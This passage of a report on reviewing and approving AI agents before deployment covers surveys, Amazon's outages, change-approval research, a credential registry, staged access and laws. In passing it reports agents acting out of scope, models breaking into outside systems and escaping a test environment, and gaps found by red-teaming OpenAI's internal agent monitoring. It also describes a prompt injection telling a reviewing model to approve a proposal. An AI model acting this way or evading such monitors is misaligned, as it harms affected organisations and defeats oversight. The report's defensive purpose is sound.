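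*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey specifically about agents, in which 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off and 49% could audit every action. Some of those agents may still have passed review, because a reviewer can decide that an agent with tight limits needs no approver. The 70% also looks high beside McKinsey's survey, in which fewer than half of organisations of any size were scaling agents. It probably describes organisations that already use agents, or includes small trials. The 49% is more worrying, because an organisation that cannot trace an agent's actions cannot tell whether the agent is doing more than was approved.

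In the other survey, by the analyst firm EMA, 65% of enterprises had seen agents act outside their intended scope (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). One harmless lapse could put a company in that group, and the agent may have passed a review first.

These headline figures are reasonable evidence that gaps in oversight are widespread. None of them gives the share of live agents that security staff never approved, and a reviewer should not use them to estimate how many unregistered agents a particular organisation has.

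### Approvals that no longer fit

Claude Code's switch to auto mode is a well-documented case of a supplier changing a product after it was approved. Anthropic announced the change, so a customer who read the announcement could have reopened the review.

Other changes are harder to spot. The OpenID Foundation told NIST that suppliers have released memory features that carry information between sessions regardless of context, sometimes without thorough vetting. An assistant approved for unrelated tasks can then bring one client's details into another client's work. The foundation also described a malicious change, in which a tool server built by researchers at first offered a "random fact of the day" and later began to steal data or manipulate other tools.

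A pilot that drifts into production rarely makes the news unless something breaks, so this example is invented. The retailer's email trial covers one ticket in 20, or ten emails a day. It goes well, and the helpdesk moves two people to other work before the trial ends. On the last day, the manager asks for another week because there is nobody to take the tickets back. After three extensions, a backlog builds up, and she raises the agent's share to one ticket in five. The agent now sends 40 emails a day, and nobody has evaluated the results of the original trial.

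Permissions can grow in the same way. Suppose the helpdesk asks six times for a 25% increase in the $1,000 daily refund cap. Each request looks modest to a reviewer who compares it with the current cap, but after the sixth the cap is $1,000 × 1.25⁶, or about $3,815. A reviewer asked to approve that nearly fourfold increase all at once would probably have wanted a new threat model. The total is even harder to see when the additions are of different kinds, such as a new data source one month and a new recipient the next, because no single number rises with each one.

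Some agents have too much access from the first day. In its filing to NIST, Anthropic says that one familiar failure of new integrations is a configuration that grants far more access than the task requires. Comparing an agent's current permissions with its original ones would not reveal this, because the original ones were already too broad.

A waiver is a recorded decision to let an agent run without meeting a requirement. This can be sensible, as when the retailer lets its agent start before the separate log store is ready because the store is due in a month. If the log project then loses its budget, the agent still has permission to run even though the reason for the waiver is gone. This example is also invented, but one large public body has deliberately made waivers part of its AI policy.

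In January 2026 the US Defense Department issued an AI strategy that treated slow approvals as barriers to remove. These barriers included authorisations to operate, the decisions that let a federal system run after a security assessment. The strategy created a board that can waive requirements not set by law. The department also aimed to make new commercial models available within 30 days of their public release. It argues that, in a military competition, moving too slowly is riskier than deploying AI that is imperfectly aligned with its users' intentions.

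That argument has some merit when slow approval keeps a useful tool from people who need it, and some approvals repeat another office's work. The strategy also does not prove that any particular agent ran unreviewed. But a 30-day target puts as much pressure on reviewers to quickly approve an agent that can change records as a chatbot that drafts summaries. Whether the waivers do harm will depend on their conditions and on whether they end.

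### Less time and less independence for reviewers

A review can also be cut so short that it loses most of its value. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine some new models, compared with months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

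Automation can shorten a review without weakening it. A program can rerun a thousand known attacks overnight, but finding an unfamiliar problem often depends on people having time to investigate something odd. The report covered the testing of models before release, so it provides little evidence about how OpenAI's customers review their agents.

A month later, the US broadcaster NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and other product risks. According to internal documents, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision listing the risks and the requirements to meet before launch. Previously, human reviewers had to approve such changes. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and kept human experts for new and complex issues.

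The plan's safety depends on who decides what is low risk. If the team that wants to launch decides, a careless or optimistic answer can keep a risky change away from the experts. The same weakness affects any company where the reviewer reports to the head of the product. NIST's rule that assessors should have no stake in the result addresses this, but a company can satisfy the rule on its organisation chart while the product head still influences the reviewer's pay or promotion. A long run of approvals may only mean that the teams do good work, but if refusals turn into approvals after a call from the product head, with no change to the design, the reviewer is probably not independent.

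### Exemptions for internal use

Companies often start safety checks at public release, although an agent in internal use may already have access to source code, staff records and the open internet. Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, before any customer was involved.

OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents also had gaps. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise by staff of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. When the exercise began on 21 July, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the scores it receives. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that the researchers estimated the monitoring system could cover only about 75% to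 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model.

By October 2026, when it published *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, OpenAI had extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

Internal use can also expose problems that a review missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that the company first gave to a limited group of its own staff. The staff saw new kinds of failure that the pre-deployment evaluations had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. Limiting the group and pausing access were both sensible, but an organisation that treats internal use as harmless practice could discover such failures only after they had affected its own systems.

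### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off rule

According to GeekWire, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's own AI coding tools had caused at least two outages at Amazon Web Services, its cloud division. Amazon acknowledged one, in December 2025, and called the claim of a second "entirely false". The December outage affected a service for tracking cloud costs in one of 39 regions. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand.

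Reviewers can learn more from Amazon's fix than from the argument about blame. The company made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that engineers could sometimes get that access without review before. An agent working with such an engineer's permissions would have been able to do the same.

A larger dispute followed in March, after outages on Amazon's retail site. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* puts the reported losses at 120,000 orders on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March. According to a Financial Times report cited in Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026), an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting the document was written for.

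Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless described the cause as "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let one team's mistake spread too far. The bad advice that led to the mistake and the missing limit that made it so damaging both matter to a security review.

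The new approval rules are also in dispute. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, cites a report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing that requirement. Canadian Occupational Safety describes a broader measure, 90 days of extra approvals and documentation for critical changes to about 335 important retail systems. The two accounts are compatible if the extra checks apply to every critical change, whether or not AI helped write it.

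Internal documents reported by CNBC and quoted by Roytburg come closest to explaining why the checks were not ready when engineers began using the tools. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, wrote that "best practices and safeguards" for generative AI were not yet fully established, and promised "controlled friction" for the most critical parts of the site. Engineers were therefore already using the tools on an important system while the company was still working out the rules.

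### Why skipping review can pay

The team that launches an agent benefits immediately, by saving hours or meeting a deadline. Any harm from an incident comes later, and much of it falls on other people. At the invented retailer, bad refunds come out of the helpdesk's budget, but a data leak would harm the whole company and the customers whose details leaked.

Suppose skipping a month of review saves the helpdesk $30,000 in staff time but adds a 2% chance of an incident costing the company $2 million. The expected loss from an incident is $40,000, so the company loses $10,000 on average by skipping the review. If the helpdesk's budget covers only a tenth of the damage, its expected loss is $4,000, and it gains $26,000 on average. The helpdesk's manager can therefore judge the risk correctly and still make a decision that is bad for the company.

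She may not learn her mistake from experience. If 20 teams each take that 2% chance independently, the probability that none has an incident is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The company would then have skipped 20 reviews and seen nothing go wrong, so the reviewers would seem to cause needless delay. And when a review does prevent an incident, nobody can point to the incident it prevented.

Suppliers face similar pressure. Anthropic told NIST that the incentives around agent tools reward "shipping fast and connecting broadly", and that the industry has no shared baseline for what is secure enough. Anthropic builds such tools, so this is partly an admission about its own market. The OpenID Foundation's members said pressure to deploy quickly was leading organisations to bypass security controls.

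In the same filing, however, Anthropic calls market incentives "broadly aligned" with better security, because large companies and regulated industries want guarantees before they trust agents with sensitive work. Anthropic released its own browser agent to about a thousand subscribers before offering it more widely. The OpenID Foundation reports that worries about identity and accountability are already slowing adoption in regulated industries. But buyers have most influence before they sign a contract. That influence does little to limit the permissions their own staff grant afterwards, and it doesn't affect agents that employees connect without telling anyone.

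## Keeping review in step with fast deployment

Teams have a reason to skip review when they can get everything their agent needs without it. An organisation can remove that reason by making approval the only way to obtain credentials, network routes and tools. A team can still build an unreviewed agent, but the agent cannot reach real systems. This works only if approvals are fast, because a team that waits too long will look for access elsewhere.

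### No approval, no access

The mechanism needs a registry, a list of approved agents that other systems check before they grant access. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend denying access to any agent or cryptographic key missing from the registry, and regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are running. OpenAI recommends a similar registry for tools, with a gateway that blocks unknown tools from live systems.

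Suppose the invented retailer's warehouse team wants an agent that reorders packing materials:

1. The team builds the agent in a test environment. Credentials there reach only invented suppliers, so the team can start the same day without asking anyone.
2. To go live, the team submits a registry entry with the agent's owner, purpose, model, instructions, tools and requested access.
3. A reviewer approves orders from two named suppliers for six months, through a purchasing account with a $500 daily limit.
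4. When the agent starts, its server proves to a credential service which version it is running. The service finds the matching entry and issues a credential that lasts 15 minutes.
5. The gateways for network traffic and tool calls check the same entry. They let the agent reach the two suppliers' ordering systems and nothing else.
6. A month later, the team adds a third supplier. The gateway refuses the connection and tells the team which limit applied and how to request a change.
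7. If nobody renews the approval after six months, the service stops issuing credentials and the agent loses access within 15 minutes.

If the team had put the agent on a live server without registering it, the credential service would not have issued it any credentials. A policy that tells staff to register their agents works only on those who know about it and choose to comply, while the credential service also stops people who have never heard of the policy.

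Anyone who can edit the registry can approve their own agent, so neither the teams that launch agents nor the agents themselves should be able to edit it. A failure of the credential service would cut off every agent within 15 minutes, so the retailer needs a standby copy of the service. An AI laboratory can use the same arrangement for agents on its own systems. It should require a registry entry before an agent gets its first real credential, even for internal use.

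### Where the scheme leaks

| Leak | Why the registry does not stop it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| An employee logs an agent in to their own account | The login looks like the employee's | Fresh confirmation by a person before payments, exports and permission changes |
| An employee connects an outside agent service to company data | The agent runs on another company's servers | An administrator's approval before any outside program can connect |
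| An old API key still works | The key predates the credential service | A search for such keys and a date on which they stop working |
| A team gives an approved agent a different job | The agent has a valid entry | Regular comparison of its actions with its stated purpose |
| An administrator creates a credential by hand | The administrator does not need the service | An alert for every credential from another source |

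Employees' use of personal accounts is the hardest gap in review to close. An employee who wants an agent to finish a job may confirm each payment without reading it, and if an employee copies customer files to a private account, the company's controls no longer apply to those copies.

Employees have much less reason to connect a private agent if they can get an approved one that they want to use the same afternoon they ask for it. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) cites research from MIT's NANDA project, which found that workers turn to unauthorised consumer applications when their employer's own AI tools disappoint them.

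### Levels of review and the reviewers' workload

If the retailer's teams submit 40 proposals a week and each needs a 20-hour review, the reviews take 800 hours a week, or 20 people working full time. Few companies would pay for that. The retailer can reduce the load by matching the depth of each review to the agent's maximum completed effect, which is the worst outcome the agent can cause before another independent decision.

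| Type of review | Maximum completed effect | Example | Reviewer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-approved pattern | Staff can undo it within a day, and no data leaves the team | Sorting tickets by topic | None |
| Short review | A loss of at most $1,000 a day, or changes that staff can fully reverse, with no free-text messages to outsiders | Ordering packing materials | 2 hours |
| Full review | Anything larger or irreversible, including disclosure of personal data and changes to other people's access | Emailing customers | 20 hours |

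Suppose 28 of the 40 proposals fit a pre-approved pattern, eight need a short review and four need a full one:

(28 × 0) + (8 × 2) + (4 × 20) = 96 hours

Three reviewers can complete the 96 hours of review in a week with some time to spare. The four riskiest proposals still get 20 hours each, or 80 hours in total.

If five of the 28 proposals are sorted wrongly and turn out to need a full review, the load rises from 96 hours to 196. Renewals also add hours. If each approval lasts a year and renewing it takes as long as the original review, the load doubles to 192 hours in the second year. Reviewing only what has changed might take a quarter of the time, which would bring the second-year total to 120 hours.

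### How a proposal ends up at the wrong level

Teams can understate their agent's risk deliberately, to avoid a full review, or unintentionally, out of optimism. They probably do this most often by reporting the agent's typical effect instead of its worst possible one. For example, a refund agent that normally pays out $300 a day still needs a full review if its account allows $5,000.

Teams can also qualify for a short review by splitting an agent into several smaller ones. Four agents with a limit of $750 a day each qualify, although together they can lose $3,000 a day. Another team might claim that a person checks every action, when that person approves hundreds of requests a day without reading them. Neither this kind of approval nor a spending limit that exists only in the agent's instructions should lower the level of review.

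The registry can prevent much of this by calculating the level from the credentials and destinations in the request, with the team's description as supporting information. It should add up the limits of agents that share an owner, an account or a purpose. Reviewers can also check a random sample of the pattern approvals. Three two-hour checks a week would raise the load from 96 hours to 102. Honest mistakes should lead to clearer forms, but a team that repeatedly understates its agents' effects can temporarily lose the right to use patterns.

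### What research on change approval found

Many software companies use a change advisory board, a committee outside the team that made the change, to approve changes to live systems. The best-known evidence against this practice is *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), a survey of almost 1,000 people by Google Cloud's DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA) programme.

The survey asked people how their organisations approved changes and how well their software releases went. The researchers sorted respondents into four groups by how often they released software, how long a change took to go live, how many changes failed and how quickly service recovered. In the lowest-performing group, the typical respondent released at most once a month and said that 46% to 60% of changes caused problems. In the other three groups, the typical share of changes that failed was between 0% and 15%.

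Respondents whose organisations required an outside board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group. DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group.

DORA's explanation is that more approvals lead to larger, less frequent releases, which fail more often. The survey data supported this. If a team finishes two small changes a day but the board meets every two weeks, about 20 changes go live together, and any of them could be the cause when something breaks.

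The survey cannot show that the boards caused the poor results, because it recorded each organisation at only one point in time. DORA observes that organisations often add approvals after releases go wrong, so some boards may be a consequence of failure. The researchers also recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, and the respondents judged their own performance.

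*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, examines records of more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. The firms' change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they considered, and some rejected nothing all year. About 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes.

Major changes are harder, so their higher failure rate does not prove that the boards were useless. A high approval rate may mean that teams fix their proposals before submitting them, but a board that never refuses a change gives little evidence that it checks anything. The FCA also found fewer incidents at firms that had kept the same governance arrangements for more than a year, and better results at firms that released smaller changes more often. Its data therefore supports stable rules and small changes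 over committee approval.

Forrester's *The New Change Management* similarly reports that effective change management was associated with more reliable services, but sending every change to a board was not linked to reliability or failure rates.

AI has since made the problem more pressing. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a survey of nearly 5,000 people, found that AI adoption was associated with faster delivery but less stable releases. DORA warned in 2026 that code written with AI can pile up waiting for manual security review. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) describes such a backlog using data from the software-testing company CircleCI. By August, broken builds had become less common, but changes were still much harder to review and merge than to start.

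### Whether the findings apply to agents

DORA's research is about changes to software, which a team can usually reverse. One of its four measures is how quickly a team restores service after a failure, and a team that recovers within an hour scores well. Fast recovery helps much less when an agent has emailed a customer's medical complaint to a stranger. DORA's failure rate also counts a brief outage and a serious leak as one failure each.

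DORA recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change, with automatic checks to catch errors. This satisfies the rule that nobody should approve their own work, but the colleague is usually working toward the same launch date. A teammate's review is adequate for a change that staff can undo. For an agent that can contact customers or grant access, the reviewer should have no stake in the launch.

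A change board also does a different job from a full agent review, so poor results from change boards are weak evidence against agent reviews. The board considers a stream of individual changes, often from a short description, while the agent review examines what one configuration could do and sets limits that apply to thousands of later actions.

The findings about workload apply better to agents. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* warns that treating all changes equally leaves reviewers too little time for those that need concentration, and recommends building security controls into the platform so that staff don't check them by hand. Both points support pre-approved patterns for work that staff can undo, but they don't justify dropping independent review of irreversible actions.

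### Pre-approved patterns and response times

A pre-approved pattern is a complete design that reviewers have already examined. For example, the retailer could offer a pattern for agents that sort text, with a fixed list of tools, a read-only credential, no internet access and logging already switched on. A team would choose its own instructions and a data source from a list. Software would then confirm that everything else matches the pattern and create the registry entry within minutes.

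A flaw in a pattern affects every agent that uses it. If 28 agents a week adopt one pattern, it covers 728 agents after half a year, so the pattern deserves far more scrutiny than a single agent. Its approval should expire on a set date, or sooner if the underlying model changes. If someone finds a flaw, the security team can suspend the pattern in the registry and cut off all 728 agents at once.

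For other proposals, the reviewers need to promise an answer by a deadline. The retailer might promise two working days for a short review and ten for a full one. Time spent waiting for information from the team doesn't count, and the reviewer has to ask for everything missing in a single request.

A missed review deadline should never count as approval, because the longest delays are likely to involve the most complicated agents. The overdue review should go to a senior manager who can supply more reviewers or postpone other work. The retailer's three full-time reviewers provide 120 hours a week, and the work takes 96. If one is away, the other two provide 80 hours, and the backlog grows by 16 hours a week. The retailer needs a trained substitute to meet its deadlines during holidays.

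### Staged access

A team can start sooner if its agent begins with little access and earns more. OpenAI recommends an expansion gate. Before an agent's reach increases, the team documents how the agent could fail or be misused, what can influence its decisions and which actions need approval. The gate should also name the results that justify the next stage. The retailer could redesign its email trial in this way:

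| Stage | What the agent may do | Requirement for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Write a reply to every ticket for staff to check and send | No serious error in 600 consecutive drafts, and at least four weeks of use |
| Limited sending | Answer one ticket in 20 by itself | 30 days without an email to the wrong person, and a drill in which staff stop the agent within 30 minutes |
| Wider sending | Answer all routine tickets, up to 40 an hour | Renewal every six months |

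The drafting stage collects evidence quickly at little risk. At 200 tickets a day, the agent produces 600 drafts in three days. If none contains a serious error, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious errors is about 0.5%. An agent that answered only one ticket in 20 would need 60 days to produce as many emails, and its mistakes would reach customers. The drafting stage still has a four-week minimum because three days may not include a sale, a postal strike or a faulty product.

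Each stage needs an end date in the registry. If the agent has not met the requirement by then, it returns to the previous stage automatically.

Anthropic's staged release of its browser agent worked similarly. Anthropic says it drew on the first subscribers' use of the agent to build safeguards before opening it to all paying users. In March 2026 the company still called it a research preview.

### Waivers

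A waiver needs an owner, a reason, a temporary limit that reduces the extra risk, and an expiry date. If the retailer lets its support agent start before the separate log store is ready, the waiver might last 30 days and lower the daily refund cap from $1,000 to $200. The credential service enforces the expiry date, so the agent loses its refund permission on day 31 if the log store still isn't ready.

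The owner should be the person whose budget or reputation would suffer from an incident, and should sign the waiver personally. If that person leaves, the successor has to sign it or let it lapse. A first renewal might need the head of security's agreement and a second the chief executive's, so that each extension gets more attention than the last.

Some requirements should never be waived. An organisation can reasonably postpone a better dashboard, but if nothing outside the agent limits how many emails it sends or whether it can change login addresses, it could cause permanent harm on the first day.

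### Reviewers who can refuse

A reviewer's decision matters only if a refusal stops the launch. The reviewer should report to someone outside the product line, such as the head of risk, and the product's managers should have no say in the reviewer's pay or promotion. In the registry scheme, an agent has no credentials without an approval, so the reviewer can enforce a refusal without having to persuade anyone.

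Teams need a right of appeal because reviewers have a reason to be too cautious. They may be blamed for an incident involving an agent they approved, but rarely for the savings lost when a safe agent waits a month. The appeal should go to an executive above both the product team and the reviewer, and the executive should have to decide within a few days. To overrule a refusal, the executive must give written reasons and take ownership of the remaining risk, and the agent stays off until they do.

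Setting a target for refusals would be a mistake because it would encourage reviewers to reject good proposals. Looking at what happened to refused proposals is more useful. In a healthy process, many will have come back with narrower permissions and passed.

### Measuring whether review keeps up

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of live agents with a current approval | Agents that got past review | Nobody can count agents that remain hidden |
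| Age of the oldest waiver, and the number past their expiry date | Temporary exceptions that became permanent | Staff can replace an old waiver with an identical new one |
| Waiting time for the slowest tenth of proposals | Delays that push teams towards private accounts | Reviewers can shorten it by approving carelessly |
| Share of sampled pattern approvals at the wrong level | Teams that understate an agent's effects | A small sample varies by chance |
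| Incidents on a path that the review did not list | Weak threat models | Few incidents may mean poor detection |

The first measure can get worse because security improves. Suppose the retailer knows of 200 live agents and has approved 180 of them, or 90%. The security team then searches login records and finds another 50 that nobody had registered. The approved share falls to 180 out of 250, or 72%, although the retailer is now better informed. If managers penalize the team for the lower figure, they give it a reason to stop searching.

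DORA suggests separately measuring the proportions of low-, medium- and high-risk changes that need manual approval. A falling proportion is good news for agents that sort tickets, but could be a warning sign for agents that move money.

### AI-assisted review

AI can speed up much of the reviewer's work. A model can compare the requested credentials with the agent's stated purpose, look for tools that can send data, draft a threat model and run the automated audits. If this cut a full review from 20 hours to 12, the weekly load would fall from 96 hours to 64.

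However, the proposal is untrusted content. An outsider or a team in a hurry might add text to a tool description that tells the reviewing model to approve it. The reviewing model may also share blind spots with the agent, especially if both come from the same company. A human reviewer who receives a confident, well-written assessment may check less carefully than one who starts without an assessment.

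Teams could also keep rewording a proposal until it passes. If the model wrongly accepts an unsafe proposal 10% of the time and its decisions on each version are independent, a team that submits five versions has a 41% chance of getting one through. The registry should therefore keep every version and send the proposal to a person after a second refusal.

To follow OpenAI's warning about advisory checks, the retailer can let the model move a proposal to a stricter level but never to a lighter one. A person decides every short or full review, and ordinary software confirms that a proposal matches a pattern. The model does not need write access to the registry, so a successful prompt injection can distort its advice but cannot directly grant access.

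### The dispute over pace

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners take the most cautious position, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may be safer.

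The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) used softer wording in July, after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment. It encouraged organisations to begin with lower-risk uses and expand autonomy as confidence and assurance grow, whereas the word "only" in the earlier guidance seems to rule out later expansion. The July statement refers readers to that guidance, so it probably does not reverse it.

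OpenAI also favours expanding access as teams gather evidence that an agent's limits are effective. Six months without an incident provide some evidence about an agent's ordinary mistakes, but little about whether its limits would stop a patient attacker who hasn't tried yet. A test showing that the payment system's limits hold is a better reason to widen access.

Anthropic warned NIST that overly prescriptive rules could lock in particular designs before anyone knows which work best. It wants the strength of controls to depend on what an agent can reach, so an agent confined to a scratch folder would need weaker controls than one that can write to production. It objects mainly to government mandates. A rule such as "no agent may spend more than $1,000 a day without another decision" leaves the design open. Pre-approved patterns are more likely to lock designs in, since teams will tend to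 build whatever passes review fastest. Reviewers can reduce that effect by setting expiry dates for the patterns and reviewing unusual designs within a reasonable time.

The two companies have a commercial interest in wider use, but the agencies' position also serves the agencies' own interests, since they face criticism for breaches and very little for lost productivity. Review may also help adoption. Riggs and colleagues found that respondents to NIST's request for information widely agreed that security concerns are a barrier to using agents. A company can respond to those concerns by showing how it limits its agents.

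The practical disagreement is about agents that handle money, personal data or messages to outsiders. A company that caps its own financial losses can reasonably go further than the agencies advise. The agencies' caution is more persuasive for data disclosures and false messages because these harm other people, at least until controls outside the model restrict who receives a message and what it can contain.

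AI laboratories face the same question with their own new models. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. A fixed wait reserves some time for testing despite the pressure to start, but it is a review only if someone examines the model during those days and can extend the wait. Two weeks may also be too short, since testers of GPT-4 reportedly found some dangerous capabilities only after two months.

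### Legal duties to review before use

Few laws in force in December 2026 require anyone to review an ordinary business agent before deployment. The main AI-specific rules cover particular uses, public agencies or the largest developers.

| Rule | Who it covers | What it requires before use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and users of AI in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and in regulated products | An assessment by the provider that the system meets the rules; some users must also assess the effect on people's rights | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for products |
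| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI, outside national security systems | Testing and a written impact assessment | Agencies had until April 2026 to comply |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | A published framework that covers risk assessment before release or extensive internal use | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | Any organisation that deploys agents | Advice to assess and limit risks, name responsible people and test | Voluntary, published in January 2026 |

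Lawmakers have postponed the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. In most of the listed areas, providers will be able to assess their own systems, so the law does not guarantee an independent reviewer. The rules would normally cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but not one that tells customers where their parcels are.

The EU's older General Data Protection Regulation already applies, whatever the AI Act's timetable. It requires organisations to assess the impact before they process personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. An agent that reads large numbers of medical or financial records could easily fall under this requirement.

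Under the US memorandum, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably obstruct critical work. The officer has to give written reasons, track the waivers centrally and report them to the White House budget office. Small, time-limited pilots can also be exempt, so an agency has to make sure each pilot actually ends.

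SB 53 is unusual because it covers AI developers' internal use of their own models. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risks from that use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight, and must regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks. Catastrophic means harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A deleted customer database would fall far below that threshold. The law does not require an outsider to approve internal use.

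The retailer's support agent is probably outside all of these AI-specific rules, though it may need a data protection assessment if the retailer has customers in Europe. The registry can record which duties apply to each agent and when they begin. If the retailer approves an applicant-screening agent in 2026, the agent would then come up for renewal before the EU's December 2027 date.
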